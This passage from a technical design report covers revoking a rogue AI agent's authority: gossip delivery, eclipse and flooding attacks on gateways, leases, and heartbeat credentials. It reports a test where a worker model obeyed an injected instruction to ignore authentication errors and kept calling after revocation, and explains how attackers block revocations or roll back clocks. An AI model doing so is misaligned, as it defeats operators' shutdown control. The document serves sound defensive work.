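A test with real software was slower. One client sent a million revocations to three others, one on a phone and two on emulated phones, and the transfers took between 801 and 1,066 seconds. Lost packets caused much of the delay. A client that had missed one set of revocations asked for everything from that set onwards, so the sender repeated sets that had already arrived, and the extra traffic caused more losses. Gateways should ask for exactly the orders they lack.

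Neither test included attackers. The design assumes that malicious clients may refuse to help but cannot drop arbitrary messages. Direct connections to issuers are recommended where an attacker might isolate a client. The measurements show that gossip can handle revocations for a country's lost documents, but they don't give a maximum delivery time for a network under attack.

### Delivery that does not depend on chance

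In *Efficient Fault-Tolerant Certificate Revocation*, Wright, Lincoln and colleagues (2000) replaced random peers with a planned network they called a depender graph. Each machine registers with k "parents", which are responsible for forwarding every revocation to it. The source sends revocations directly to a first group of machines, and the links never form a loop. Every working machine then receives every revocation even if any k − 1 others fail.

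The proof is by contradiction. Suppose fewer than k machines have failed and some working machine G never receives the revocation. G has k parents, so at least one still works. That parent can't have received the revocation, or it would have forwarded it, so it must have a working parent that didn't receive it either. This chain of parents must end, because the network is finite and has no loops, and it can end only at a machine in the first group. But working machines in that group receive revocations directly from the source, so G cannot exist.

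One honest parent is enough because every machine checks the signatures. The later version, *Depender Graphs*, notes that with unsigned messages a machine would need 2k + 1 parents to outvote k dishonest ones.

Delivery also depends on a working source, which Wright and colleagues suggest splitting among several parties that sign jointly. In the example deployment, each gateway in the first group should be connected to at least five replicas, so that three signatures still arrive if two replicas send nothing. Wright and colleagues also warn that links which look separate may run through one switch, whose failure would cut several at once. Their procedure for replacing failed machines handles crashes but not malicious behaviour, so an attacker might be able to exploit the replacement process.

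Guaranteed delivery can still be slow. In the simplest network design, each new machine takes the k most recent ones as its parents. With three parents each, the last of 1,000 gateways would be more than 330 hops from the source, so an order would take over 33 seconds to reach it at 100 milliseconds per hop. A layered network can deliver every order within three hops if the authority sends it to 10 gateways, those forward it to 100 more, and those forward it to the remaining 890. Each gateway still has three parents, but some must forward to 30 others.

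### Probable or certain

The table compares the two approaches for one order among 1,000 gateways. The message counts assume that every gateway forwards the order.

| Method | Silent gateways | Chance that every honest gateway gets the order | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, 10 recipients each | None | 96% | 10,000 |
| Wave, 10 recipients each | 300 | 53% | 10,000 |
| Wave, 20 recipients each | 300 | 99.94% | 20,000 |
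| Planned network, 3 parents each | Any 2 | Certain | 3,000 |
| Planned network, 301 parents each | Any 300 | Certain | 211,000 |

The planned network has less overhead and is more reliable when the attacker holds very few gateways. Its guarantee holds whichever two gateways the attacker captures, but an attacker who learns the plan and captures the three parents of gateway G can block every order to G. Random gossip has no such fixed weak point and copes with hundreds of silent gateways with moderate overhead, but every order has a small chance of failure. If each order has about a 96% chance of reaching every gateway, a company that issues 1,000 orders a year should expect about 44 of them to miss at least one. If the chance of failure is one in a million, the company should expect one such order in a thousand years, provided that the attacker cannot influence the random choices.

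With only 1,000 gateways, every replica can also send each order directly to every gateway. This takes 7,000 messages per order, and no captured gateway can interfere by refusing to forward. Gossip is then needed only to reach gateways that the attacker has cut off from the replicas but not from the other gateways.

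## Checking whether an attacker can cut off gossip

Gossip delivers a revocation order on time only if honest gateways stay connected and the attacker cannot influence which peers they contact. Attackers can break either condition without forging anything, so signatures don't stop them. In an eclipse attack, the attacker surrounds a single gateway with captured machines. The attacker can also capture the machines that link two groups of honest gateways, so that an order issued in one group never reaches the other.

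*On the Robustness of Gossip Protocols in Modern Blockchains* (Li, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with two layouts of seven machines. In one, an attacker who captures two well-placed machines leaves no more than two of the five honest ones able to reach each other. In the other, the five honest machines stay connected whichever two the attacker captures. To predict delivery, the designer therefore has to know how the machines connect as well as how many are captured.

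### Bad luck and careful targeting

Suppose each gateway keeps 10 fixed peers, chosen uniformly at random, and the attacker holds 300 of the 1,000 gateways. The probability that the attacker holds all 10 peers of a particular honest gateway is 0.3^10, or about 0.000006. The chance that this happens to at least one of the 700 honest gateways is about 0.4%.

An attacker who knows the links and can choose which machines to capture does far better. Ten captures are enough to surround gateway G, so 300 captures can surround at least 30 gateways. Li, Albrecht and colleagues simulated 1,000 machines with an average of eight links each and had the attacker capture the best-connected third. A typical message reached 64% of all machines. Since 67% were honest, about 28 honest machines missed it. Delivery took 3.1 seconds instead of 1.5. With 15 links each, nearly every honest machine received the messages,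 and further links added little in networks of up to 5,000 machines.

The gateways in the example deployment choose new peers for every order, so there are no fixed links to study. In many real networks, however, an attacker can influence which peers a node chooses.

### Strangers on the peer list

A machine in a public network learns about possible peers from published directories and from whoever contacts it. In *Eclipse Attacks on Ethereum's Peer-to-Peer Network*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how an attacker can exploit this on Ethereum, a large blockchain. On a test network, their attack took over all the outgoing connections of a restarted machine in 19 of 20 trials. They estimate that isolating a machine there would take 304 public internet addresses, which is a small expense for a serious attacker.

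The trials somewhat favoured the attacker, because Shi and colleagues switched off some of the limits on connections from one address and simulated the step of getting hostile entries into the public directory. On the main network, where they tested only incoming connections, the attack filled all of them within two days in 24 of 40 trials. A machine was most vulnerable when it restarted, because it dropped its existing connections and had to find peers again. The most common Ethereum program had 56 releases in under 32 months, and installing one generally means a restart.

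Joining a network under many false names is called a Sybil attack. If the attacker in the example deployment could add 2,000 false gateways to the list without capturing any more machines, 2,300 of the list's 3,000 entries would be hostile. The chance that all 10 of a gateway's peers are hostile would rise from 0.000006 to about 0.07, and the attacker would surround an average of 49 of the 700 honest gateways.

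### Two protocols that save traffic

In flooding, a form of gossip, each machine forwards a new message to every peer. This wastes traffic, since most machines receive several copies. *Attacking P2P Networks* (Li, Paramonov and Vonlanthen, 2026) examines two protocols that reduce the waste and finds that an attacker can exploit the method each one uses.

GossipSub, which Ethereum uses, has each machine send full messages only to a "mesh" of about eight peers. Each machine scores its peers, mainly by how often they are first to deliver a new message. If its mesh has too many peers, it keeps the four with the highest scores and fills most of the remaining places at random. It also regularly exchanges lists of recent message IDs with peers outside the mesh, and can request any message it lacks.

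DOG, designed for the blockchain software CometBFT, keeps all connections but switches off forwarding routes. If machine B sends C a message from A that C already has, C can notify B, and B then stops forwarding A's messages to C.

| | GossipSub | DOG |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker has | 100 machines in different places, private links with 80% of the usual delay, and many identities | One machine with five identities, and knowledge of how the others connect |
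| Result | About 20% of 1,000 nodes lose all the mesh places that depend on scores to the attacker | No machine in a 40-node network forwards messages any more |
| Time needed | Under 3.5 minutes, for many nodes in parallel | At least one second per route if the attacker works through them in turn |
| Kind of evidence | Calculation on a flat map with evenly spread nodes | Simulated network with fixed connections |
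| What can still arrive | Messages requested through the identifier lists, and messages from peers configured by hand | Messages sent directly from a publisher to its neighbours |

The attacker in both cases uses only valid messages. The GossipSub result doesn't depend on the size of the network, so the same 100 machines would separate a similar share of a much larger one. The 20% comes from a strict test, in which the attacker has to be first with six-sevenths of the messages. If the threshold is four-fifths, the share is about 40%. The share can grow further because the attacker gets a head start on any message that a separated node publishes.

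GossipSub is partly protected because each node keeps at least two connections that it opened itself. To take these over as well, the attacker must control part of the pool from which nodes choose replacements. In one example, an attacker controlling 2% of the pool gains both connections about a quarter of the time. Li, Paramonov and Vonlanthen did not analyse the exchange of identifier lists, so they have not established that a node outside the mesh receives nothing. Their result is a serious warning about the mesh, but it does not prove that an attacker can cut off a GossipSub node completely.

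DOG can fail without any attacker. Suppose five machines, A to E, form a ring and want no duplicates:

1. A publishes a message. It travels through B to C and through E to D, and C and D then send each other a useless copy. C stops forwarding B's messages to D, and D stops forwarding E's messages to C.
2. C publishes a message, and the same thing happens on the other side of the ring. A stops forwarding B's messages to E, and E stops forwarding D's messages to A.
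3. B publishes a message. A and C receive it, but neither forwards it, so D and E never receive it.

In DOG, a machine restores routes when it receives too few duplicate messages. But if it receives no messages at all, it takes no action, so this rule does not help a machine that an attacker has cut off completely.

### Why speed and thrift help the attacker

Both protocols use past deliveries to decide which paths to keep. This is reasonable when slow links and crashed machines are the only problems. But an attacker can use fast links and behave well until the protocols have dropped the honest paths. The protocols also remove duplicate copies of messages, which would have served as backups when another path failed.

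How well GossipSub holds up in testing depends heavily on the attacker the testers assume. *GossipSub* (2020), the paper that introduced its defences, reported that it was "totally immune" to a flood of false identities, but the attackers in that test were newcomers competing against peers with established scores. *Security Review of Ethereum Beacon Clients* (2021) reports that the auditing firm Least Authority rated the scoring mechanism high risk in 2020. *Verification of GossipSub in ACL2s* (2023) describes a formal analysis which found that scores do not reliably remove misbehaving peers, and the developers confirmed the resulting attacks. The attackers in the 2026 work go further by earning the best scores.

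An attacker can also largely evade scoring by forwarding most messages and dropping only some. When Li, Albrecht and colleagues had hostile machines drop between a tenth and half of all messages, the scores barely changed, and a few honest machines in the smaller networks missed the dropped messages. This matters for revocation because an attacker needs to drop only one order to protect agent 18.

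Revocations are also too rare for GossipSub's default settings, which penalise a peer that relays fewer than 10 messages a second. At one message every 100 seconds, and with no attacker, honest machines in a network of up to 200 penalised and disconnected each other until messages reached only about 10% of the network. A company that issues 1,000 revocation orders a year sends one about every nine hours, so it would have to change these settings or send enough other traffic over the same network.

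The savings are hardly worth this risk for such small messages. In simulations by Li, Albrecht and colleagues, sending 80 kilobytes to 1,000 machines took 685 megabytes of traffic on a random network where each machine had 15 links, and 337 megabytes on GossipSub. If an order is one kilobyte, the random network would need about 9 megabytes in total, or 9 kilobytes per gateway.

### Surviving a flood of bogus messages

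An attacker can also block a gateway without capturing any of its peers, by sending it more messages than it can check. Suppose a gateway can check four messages in a round and the attacker sends it 128 bogus ones. A genuine message that arrives in the same round then has about a 3% chance of being checked.

Flooding a gateway keeps news from reaching it if the gateways only push. If they only pull, flooding the gateway that has the news keeps the news from leaving, because requests for it are lost in the flood. Badishi, Keidar and Sasson (2006) calculated in *Exposing and Eliminating Vulnerabilities to Denial of Service Attacks* that with pull alone, a message under this attack has a 30% chance of still being stuck at its source after 10 rounds.

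The Drum protocol uses both push and pull and reserves separate capacity for each, so a flood of one kind can't use up the capacity for the other. It also receives replies on randomly chosen ports (numbered entry points), which the attacker cannot guess in time. A flooded gateway can therefore still request news from an unflooded one and receive the reply.

In simulations with 1,000 machines, the attacker flooded 10% of them. Drum's delivery time stayed the same however strong the flood became, while the times for push alone and pull alone grew in proportion to the flood's strength. Tests on 50 real machines showed the same pattern. When Badishi and colleagues removed either the random ports or the separate budgets, Drum's delivery time also grew with the flood. Against the full protocol, an attacker with plenty of traffic does the most damage by spreading it over every machine. No gossip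 protocol can avoid slowing down under that attack.

Drum assumes that the flood comes from outside the group, that every machine has a complete and unchanging list of members, and that the flood doesn't fill the network cable. The example deployment can meet the second condition fairly well, but it needs its network provider to filter traffic to meet the third. It also needs other defences against captured gateways, because these are inside the group.

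### Choosing peers when some members are hostile

Networks too large for complete lists need a way to limit the hostile entries on partial lists. *Brahms* (Bortnikov, Gurevich and colleagues, 2009) explains how quickly those entries can take over. Suppose half the entries on every list are hostile and each machine refreshes its list by asking its peers for theirs. The hostile peers return only hostile names, and the honest peers return lists that are half hostile. The new list is then 75% hostile, and the next refresh raises that share further.

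An attack on one machine reinforces itself in a similar way. *AUPE* (2026), which presents a more recent protocol for choosing peers, notes that a targeted machine requests more names from hostile peers and announces itself to fewer honest ones. It therefore gradually disappears from honest machines' lists and receives fewer honest announcements.

Brahms limits how many announcements each machine can send, ignores updates in any round with suspiciously many announcements, and balances announced names against requested ones. Its most interesting defence is a second list of names. For each place on this list, a machine picks a random function that turns names into numbers, and keeps the name with the smallest number so far. A name always gets the same number from a given function, so a hostile machine gains nothing by announcing itself repeatedly. Each machine fills a tenth of its working list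 from this second list.

In simulations with 1,000 machines, where hostile ones sent 20% of all announcements, an attacked machine with a 20-entry list lost its last honest connection after about 10 rounds if it didn't use that tenth. When it did, it stayed connected, and the hostile share of the second list rose at first, then fell back to the attackers' true 20% share of the network. Bortnikov and colleagues simulated up to 4,000 machines. They assume that each machine has only one identity, for example because an authority issues certificates.

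The company needs no such sampling as long as every gateway has the complete signed list, because hostile gateways cannot push honest names off it. The list then becomes a target. Johansen and colleagues (2015) observe that errors in maintaining membership information can cripple any fault tolerance built on it. Adding a gateway should therefore require the same agreement among replicas as a new grant, so that two captured replicas can't add 2,000 names. A restarting gateway should load the list from its own disk and check the signatures, instead of getting the list from the first machines that contact it.

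Public networks that can't issue certificates have to tie influence to something scarce. *The Generals Scuttlebutt* presents a gossip protocol that does this for blockchains in which voting power depends on how much money a participant has locked up. The protocol is designed to withstand attackers with limited resources.

### Fixed links and separate paths

Links that an operator sets by hand do not depend on scores or on who makes contact first. Li, Paramonov and Vonlanthen state that their GossipSub attack cannot displace these links. They also show that if every machine keeps just two links to peers picked independently and uniformly at random, the chance that the network splits falls towards zero as the network grows.

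Each gateway in the example deployment should therefore keep fixed links to at least five replicas, so that it can still get three signatures if two replicas send nothing. It should also contact random gateways, because anyone who reads the configuration knows which fixed links to cut.

A second way of choosing peers helps even when messages travel over the same cables. GossipSub sends its identifier lists to peers picked at random. Li, Albrecht and colleagues compared it with a random network in which each machine had eight links. A third of the machines were hostile, and others went offline and returned. The random network no longer reached enough machines for Byzantine agreement once 5% of machines were coming and going, whereas GossipSub still reached enough until that share rose to 20%.

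None of this helps if all the traffic to gateway G passes through one router that the attacker controls. G then needs another path, such as a mobile connection from a different provider. The company should check that the two providers do not rent the same cable. Kucherenko and colleagues warn that users who want to compare messages outside the main system have trouble finding a suitable separate network. This is easier for a company that owns all its gateways, but a second connection for each of 1,000 gateways is still expensive, so the gateways that guard the most dangerous actions should get one first.

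### A test procedure

The company should test delivery on a copy of the deployment, with orders that revoke dummy agents. It should first run the copy without an attack, at the real message rate and with ordinary restarts, because some protocols fail when traffic is light. It can then inject one problem at a time:

- Make 10%, 20% and then 30% of gateways silent, first at random and then by choosing the best-connected ones or all the current peers of one gateway.
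- Let the hostile gateways forward everything except one order.
- Give the hostile gateways faster links than the honest ones.
- Send a fixed amount of bogus traffic to one gateway, then spread it over 10% of them, then over all.
- Restart a gateway while hostile machines compete for its connections and unlisted machines try to join.

The flooding test follows the method of Badishi and colleagues. If the same amount of traffic does more damage when the attacker concentrates it, the protocol has a weak point. After testing each problem separately, the company should test the combinations that its list of attack patterns allows.

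The main measurement is how many honest gateways lack the order at the deadline, which is 13 seconds in the earlier calculation. Average coverage of 99.9% can occur even if the same gateway misses every order, so the test should also record which gateways miss an order, how long the slowest gateway takes to receive it, and how many honest peers each gateway contacts.

Comparing results with the theory can reveal bias in how gateways choose peers. If 300 gateways are silent, each of the others sends to 10 peers, and there are no pulls, a single wave should reach every honest gateway in about 53% of trials. A much lower figure suggests that the choice of peers is not uniform or messages are getting lost. Over many rounds, each gateway should contact hostile peers about 30% of the time. If that share rises during an attack, the attacker is influencing which peers are chosen.

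To be 95% confident that fewer than one order in a million misses an honest gateway, the company needs about three million test orders without a miss, which takes 35 days at one order a second. The result applies only to the attacks that the testers injected.

### How a cut-off gateway shows itself

A company that sends an order every nine hours on average will often send none for a whole afternoon, and a gateway can't distinguish that silence from an attack unless messages are due at regular times.

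Each replica can provide these by signing a statement every 10 seconds that contains the time and a checksum of all the revocation orders it holds. A gateway that stops receiving fresh statements can detect a problem within seconds. If the attacker lets the statements through but drops the order against agent 18, the checksum won't match the gateway's own record, and the gateway can request the missing order. The statements also expose an attacker who forwards just enough traffic to look normal, as the GossipSub attack requires.

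The gateway needs statements from five replicas, because captured replicas can leave an order out. Once the operator has five receipts for an order, at most four replicas can issue a statement without it, so any five fresh statements include at least one that reveals the gap. A captured replica can also cause a false alarm by sending a checksum for orders that don't exist, but it can't produce a matching order with three valid signatures.

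A gateway that detects a gap can refuse actions until it has caught up, but its alarm may not reach anyone if the attacker also blocks outgoing messages. The company should have every gateway return a signed acknowledgement of the latest statements, and look for gateways whose acknowledgements stop or fall behind. With 1,000 gateways, this adds about 100 short messages a second. A captured gateway can acknowledge an order and ignore it, so acknowledgements confirm delivery only to honest gateways. If gateway G's acknowledgements stop, the operator can't tell whether G has lost power or an attacker has surrounded it until someone reaches G by another path.

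## Making authority expire when no news arrives

If an attacker has surrounded gateway G, no revocation order reaches it, however often the other machines send one. Until now, G has accepted a valid credential unless it held a revocation order. The operator can still stop agent 18 there if G instead requires recent signed proof that the agent's authority still stands. The operator then revokes the agent by no longer issuing the proof, and blocking messages to G cannot prolong the agent's access.

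The drawbacks of this method are that the time limit depends on G's clock and that an attacker who blocks the proofs can stop agents that have done nothing wrong.

### Leases and short-lived certificates

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) used expiry to keep copies of files consistent across a network. A lease gives its holder specified rights over something for a limited time. In their example, a workstation fetches a program from a file server and gets a 10-second lease with it. The workstation can run its stored copy without contacting the server until the lease expires, and then it has to check again. Before the server installs a new version, every leaseholder must approve. If one doesn't answer, the server waits for that lease to expire, so a broken connection delays the update by at most ten seconds.

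For files that many workstations use, the server extends the leases by broadcast at regular intervals. To change a file, it leaves that file's lease out of the next broadcast and waits for the old one to expire, so it doesn't have to ask every workstation. Heartbeats apply the same method to an agent's authority.

The holder must stop using its copy slightly early, because the lease took time to arrive and the two clocks may disagree:

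usable time = lease term − delivery time − clock error.

With a 10-second lease, a delivery time of 0.1 seconds and a clock error of 1 second, the workstation can use its copy for 8.9 seconds. Short leases also add little load to the server. Gray and Cheriton calculated that with 10-second leases, the server's total load would be within 5% of its load with leases that never expire.

The guarantee fails if a workstation keeps using an expired copy, and Gray and Cheriton exclude such Byzantine behaviour. An agent under an attacker's control would keep using its expired authority, so the gateway has to enforce the expiry.

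Web certificates are moving towards shorter lifetimes too. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), where certificate issuers and browser makers set common rules, decided to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. Under its *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the limit has been 200 days since 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

Under the same rules, issuers don't have to support revocation for short-lived certificates, which last at most seven days. They must revoke other certificates within 24 hours or five days, depending on the reason. A browser that relies on a stored status response may keep accepting a revoked certificate, because these responses can be valid for up to ten days. A seven-day certificate can therefore stop working sooner than an ordinary one that its issuer revoked promptly. But seven days is far too long for an agent that makes several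 calls a second.

### Cars whose clocks stop

*Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) applies expiry to cars that warn each other about traffic and road conditions. A hacked car could send false warnings, so an authority needs a way to exclude it. Each car has a protected chip that holds its keys and signs its messages. The attacker may control everything else in the car, including the software that passes messages to the chip.

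Earlier designs sent the chip an order to delete its keys, and some added regular keep-alive messages so that the chip would also delete its keys after a long silence. An attacker could defeat this by dropping the order and letting the keep-alive messages through. Scopelliti and colleagues combined the two in one message, called a heartbeat, which contains the current time and a list of recently revoked pseudonyms, the temporary names under which cars send messages. The chip has no trusted clock, so it takes its time from the latest heartbeat.

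If the hacked car passes the chip a heartbeat that lists one of the car's pseudonyms, the chip stops signing. If the car withholds the heartbeat, the chip's clock doesn't advance, so the timestamps on its messages fall further behind until other cars reject them.

Suppose cars reject messages more than 30 seconds old, and the authority revokes a car at noon. Its chip can't sign a message with a time later than 12:00:00, so the other cars stop accepting its messages once their own time passes 12:00:30. Their time also comes from heartbeats and may be up to 30 seconds behind, so the last acceptance happens by 12:01:00. In general, other cars stop accepting a revoked car's messages within twice the maximum message age. Scopelliti and colleagues used Tamarin, an automated proof tool, to prove the first step, that acceptance ends at 12:00:30 on the receiving car's clock. The step from there to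 12:01:00 depends on their assumption that honest cars are never further behind than the maximum message age.

They also simulated 400 vehicles, a tenth of them malicious, in a network that delivered only 20% of heartbeats on time. Revocation took a median of 32 seconds against attackers who dropped every heartbeat that listed them, and 99% of revocations took effect within 40 seconds. A shorter maximum age would stop attackers sooner but exclude more honest cars. A chip whose time has fallen too far behind revokes itself when it receives a current message, even if the car was only out of range. The authority then has to restore it.

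An AI agent's operator can borrow the idea of putting the revocation list and the sign of life in one message, so that an attacker cannot drop one and deliver the other. The checksums in the replicas' regular statements do this for gateways. But a gateway that an attacker might isolate also needs its own clock. If gateway G took its time only from heartbeats, as the chip does, and an attacker cut it off, its time would stop advancing and it would keep accepting agent 18's last heartbeat.

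### Heartbeats for agents

Deochake published heartbeat-bound credentials in May 2026, for agents that start other agents. With the recommended settings, the protocol works as follows:

1. The parent agent creates the child's keys and its credential. The credential ties the child to the parent's heartbeat key, and gateways store the public half of that key in advance.
2. The protocol divides time into numbered 10-second intervals. In each one, the parent signs the current number and sends this heartbeat to its children.
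3. When a child wants to act, the gateway sends it a random number. The child signs that number together with its latest heartbeat, so nobody can reuse the reply later.
4. The gateway checks both signatures and the tie between parent and child. It then subtracts the heartbeat's interval number from the current one by its own clock, and refuses the child if the difference is more than three.
5. To revoke the children, the operator shuts down the parent, which stops signing heartbeats.

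Suppose the operator shuts down the parent at 14:10:00, just after it has signed the heartbeat for the interval that begins at that moment. The gateway accepts this heartbeat during the same interval and the next three, until its own clock reads 14:10:40. If that clock is one second slow, the true time is 14:10:41. The exposure window is therefore

maximum heartbeat age + interval + clock error = 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds.

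The interval appears in the sum because the gateway counts in whole intervals. If the operator shuts down the parent at 14:10:09, the last heartbeat still expires at 14:10:40, so the children have only 31 seconds left, plus any clock error. A gateway that compared exact times could reduce the limit to 31 seconds in every case, but legitimate agents would have less time to replace a lost heartbeat.

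The example deployment also counts in whole intervals, so its limit is 41 seconds too. The replicas sign its heartbeats, so the 41 seconds begin when too few replicas will still sign. Gossip should stop agent 18 within about 13 seconds at gateways that the attacker hasn't isolated, and expiry stops it at the others.

### Three gaps in the written protocol

Deochake proposes revoking a single child by having the parent stop sending it heartbeats. But a heartbeat contains only the parent's public key, the interval number and the parent's signature, so all the children receive the same one. A sibling can pass its copy to the excluded child, and an attacker who reads network traffic can collect one. The example deployment avoids this by naming a single agent in each heartbeat.

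As written, the check also covers only the direct parent. If the operator shuts down the root of a hierarchy, the coordinators below it may still be running and signing heartbeats for their own workers. The gateway therefore needs a fresh heartbeat from every level above the agent. Deochake probably intends this, because the work required for a check in the paper grows with the depth of the hierarchy.

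The printed rule rejects heartbeats that are too old but not ones dated in the future. This is dangerous because a parent can announce a shutdown with a special heartbeat numbered 2^64 − 1. If the parent signs that heartbeat like any other, a child could keep it and use it indefinitely at a gateway that follows the printed rule. Deochake reports that the tested software did reject future heartbeats, so the paper probably omits this check. Anyone who implements the protocol should add it, allowing for the known clock error.

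### What the tests measured

With 10-second intervals, Deochake measured an exposure of 39.2 seconds, against a theoretical 40 without clock error. With 2-second intervals, the figures were 7.8 and 8.

Deochake also repeated the test in which five workers had made 175 calls after their orchestrator was shut down. With heartbeats set for a 20-second limit, the workers made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none afterwards. In a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents, all 48 agents below the root lost access within 16 seconds of its shutdown.

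Another test shows why the check belongs outside the agent. Deochake gave a worker a malicious instruction to ignore all authentication errors and continue. When the only defence was a guardrail, software that screens the model's inputs and outputs, the worker made 20 successful calls after its revocation. With heartbeats, the model still followed the instruction and tried ten more calls, but all of them failed.

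The protection has little overhead. It added 0.71% to the total time of five software tasks, and heartbeats for 1,000 agents use about 16 kilobytes a second.

This is still one author's proposal, and Deochake ran the benchmarks on a single Apple workstation with 8 gigabytes of memory. Some tests added artificial delays and packet loss, but none used machines in different regions. The results are good evidence that the software enforces the time limit, but weak evidence about how reliably heartbeats would reach agents across a real network, which Deochake leaves to future work.

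One result exceeded its stated bound of 8 seconds: in a three-level hierarchy, the grandchild lost access after 8.16 seconds. Deochake counts the test as passed and doesn't explain the difference. The way the test measured time may explain it. The theorem limits the time of the last successful attempt, but 8.16 seconds is when the gateway refused one. If the test made attempts only at intervals, the last success could have come before 8 seconds. A designer should repeat the test and record the times of both the last success and the first refusal, since even a small real excess would mean that the derivation leaves something out.

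### Turning back the clock

Each second that a gateway's clock is behind can add a second to the exposure. When Deochake set the clock back by 30 seconds, the measured exposure rose from 40 seconds to 70. Gray and Cheriton described the same danger for leases, where a slow clock at the holder breaks the guarantee and a fast one only causes extra traffic.

An attacker who can repeatedly set the clock does much more damage. If the attacker resets G's clock to 14:10:00 every half minute, the heartbeat that agent 18 received at 14:10:00 never expires at G.

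Isolation also makes G's clock less reliable, even without tampering, because an attacker who cuts G off probably cuts it off from its time servers too. Deochake puts the drift of an uncorrected quartz clock at 1.7 seconds a day. At that rate, drift alone uses up the one-second allowance in about 14 hours and can add 12 seconds to the exposure in a week. The company should either allow for more clock error or have gateways refuse agents after a few hours without a trusted time source.

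Gateways can also use heartbeats to set a lower bound on the current time. If agent 42 presents a valid heartbeat for 14:25:00 to G, the true time can't be much earlier than that, so G can refuse agent 18's heartbeat from 14:10:00 whatever G's own clock reads. Two captured replicas can't abuse this by signing a heartbeat for next year, because a heartbeat needs five signatures. The defence doesn't help if agent 18 is the only agent that visits G.

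For machines without a reliable clock, Deochake suggests numbering the heartbeats. The gateway remembers the last number it accepted and allows only a higher one, at most three ahead. Deochake calculates a limit of 30 seconds, provided heartbeats arrive in order. But suppose gateway G last accepted number 100 and agent 18 has saved numbers 101, 102 and 103. The agent can present them an hour later, and without a clock G can't detect the delay. The numbers still prevent reuse, but the 30-second limit doesn't hold against an agent that saves its heartbeats.

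### Stolen keys and heartbeats made in advance

A thief who copies a child's key and its latest heartbeat can impersonate the child only while heartbeats keep coming. In Deochake's test, the thief and the real child both lost access 13.2 seconds after the parent's revocation. Expiry gives no such protection if the thief has the parent's heartbeat key. In the example deployment, the equivalent theft would require the keys of five replicas.

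A parent that expects to lose its connection can sign heartbeats for future intervals and hand them out early. Deochake lists this among the measures that reduce false refusals "without weakening safety", arguing that the operator can still replace the heartbeat key. But replacing the key requires a message to the gateway, and if an attacker blocks it, the agent can use the stored heartbeats one after another as their intervals arrive. Each extra heartbeat adds 10 seconds, so handing out three in advance raises the limit from 41 seconds to 71.

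### A cut-off parent looks revoked

Deochake also claims that the heartbeat check is an "eventually perfect" failure detector, with revoked parents in place of crashed machines. A failure detector is a mechanism that reports which machines have crashed. In Chandra and Toueg's 1996 classification, an eventually perfect detector may make mistakes at first, but from some moment on it reports every crashed machine and no working one.

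Only half of the claim holds during a lasting network failure. The operator can still rely on revoked agents stopping, but not on legitimate agents being able to continue. A revoked parent signs nothing new, so every gateway with a sound clock rejects its children within the limit and keeps rejecting them. But if an attacker permanently separates a working parent from its children, the gateways keep rejecting those children too. In describing network failures, Deochake writes that gateways can't distinguish this case from revocation. The check is therefore eventually perfect only if heartbeats eventually arrive in time.

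### The price for legitimate agents

An attacker who blocks an agent's heartbeats for about 40 seconds stops that agent. An attacker who silences three replicas for that long stops all 200 agents. Deochake calls a freeze after 40 seconds unacceptable for mission-critical work.

Ordinary packet loss also causes some false refusals. Deochake simulated 100 children over 100 intervals and counted how often a legitimate child lacked a fresh heartbeat. In steady running, this happens only after a child misses four heartbeats in a row. If losses are independent with probability *p*, the chance of that is *p*⁴, or 0.01% at 10% loss. The simulation gave 0.15%, fifteen times as much.

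The start of the simulation probably explains the gap. A child that misses its very first heartbeat has no older one to use, so it fails immediately. If every child starts with none, the expected number of refusals per child over 100 intervals is

*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + 97*p*⁴.

Dividing by 100 gives rates close to Deochake's:

| Heartbeats lost | False refusals in the simulation | Calculated, including the start | Calculated for steady running |
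|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| 5% | 0.07% | 0.05% | 0.0006% |
| 10% | 0.15% | 0.12% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 0.39% | 0.40% | 0.16% |
| 30% | 1.24% | 1.20% | 0.81% |

If this explanation is right, the company can prevent most of these refusals at low loss rates by delivering the first heartbeat with the credential. Its 200 agents go through 1.7 million agent-intervals a day. With this change, about 170 false refusals a day would remain at 10% loss, but only about one every two months at 1% loss.

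Sending each heartbeat over two independent paths reduces a 10% loss rate to 1%. In Deochake's simulation, this cut false refusals from 0.15% to 0.01%. All these figures assume that losses are independent, but a real outage tends to block many heartbeats in a row. If both paths share a cable, an attacker can still stop the agents by cutting it for a minute.

### When to fail closed and when to fail open

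Failing closed gives saboteurs an easy way to halt the company's work. But if gateways fail open, an attacker who wants to protect agent 18 only has to block its heartbeats, and the 41-second limit no longer holds. Deochake argues for failing closed wherever a rogue agent can cause irreversible harm. That is the right default, but refusing some actions can itself cause harm, so the company should choose whether to fail open or closed for each type of action.

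| Action | Without a fresh heartbeat | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay money, delete data, deploy code | Refuse | The company may be unable to undo it |
| Start another agent or delegate permissions | Refuse | The new authority could outlast the old |
| Read confidential records | Refuse | Nobody can take back a leak |
| Read public documents | Allow | A revoked agent gains almost nothing |
| Pause a job or close a valve | Allow if it can only reduce danger | Refusal could leave a hazard in place |
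| Steer a moving machine | Switch to a fixed safe routine | Stopping dead and carrying on may both be dangerous |

The fifth row needs care because an attacker may find a harmful use for an action that looks safe. For example, pausing a backup does not reduce the danger if the agent is about to delete the original files. The gateway should allow only specific commands that an engineer has reviewed, and limit how often an agent can use them.

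Instead of choosing between refusing and allowing, gateways can also set a different maximum heartbeat age for each action. For payments, a gateway might accept heartbeats up to 10 seconds old, limiting exposure to 10 + 10 + 1 = 21 seconds. For routine internal searches, it might accept heartbeats up to five minutes old, limiting exposure to 311 seconds. A short network failure would then stop payments almost at once but leave the searches running. Deochake's optional grace period similarly adds a fixed number of intervals to the limit. Either way, the company knows the longest possible exposure for each action, which it would not know if the gateway failed open.

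### Delaying the action

For actions that can wait, the gateway can accept a request now and carry it out later, after checking the agent's authority again. Ramil and colleagues propose this for trades on a blockchain. In their example, any trade above $10,000 waits 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes, while a revocation becomes final after about 20 blocks.

An agent submits a $50,000 trade, and its owner submits a revocation five blocks later. The revocation is final by block 25, counted from the trade's submission. At block 64, the program that controls the funds checks the agent's authority again and cancels the trade. An attacker who reorders the two pending transactions gains nothing, because the trade can't go through before block 64.

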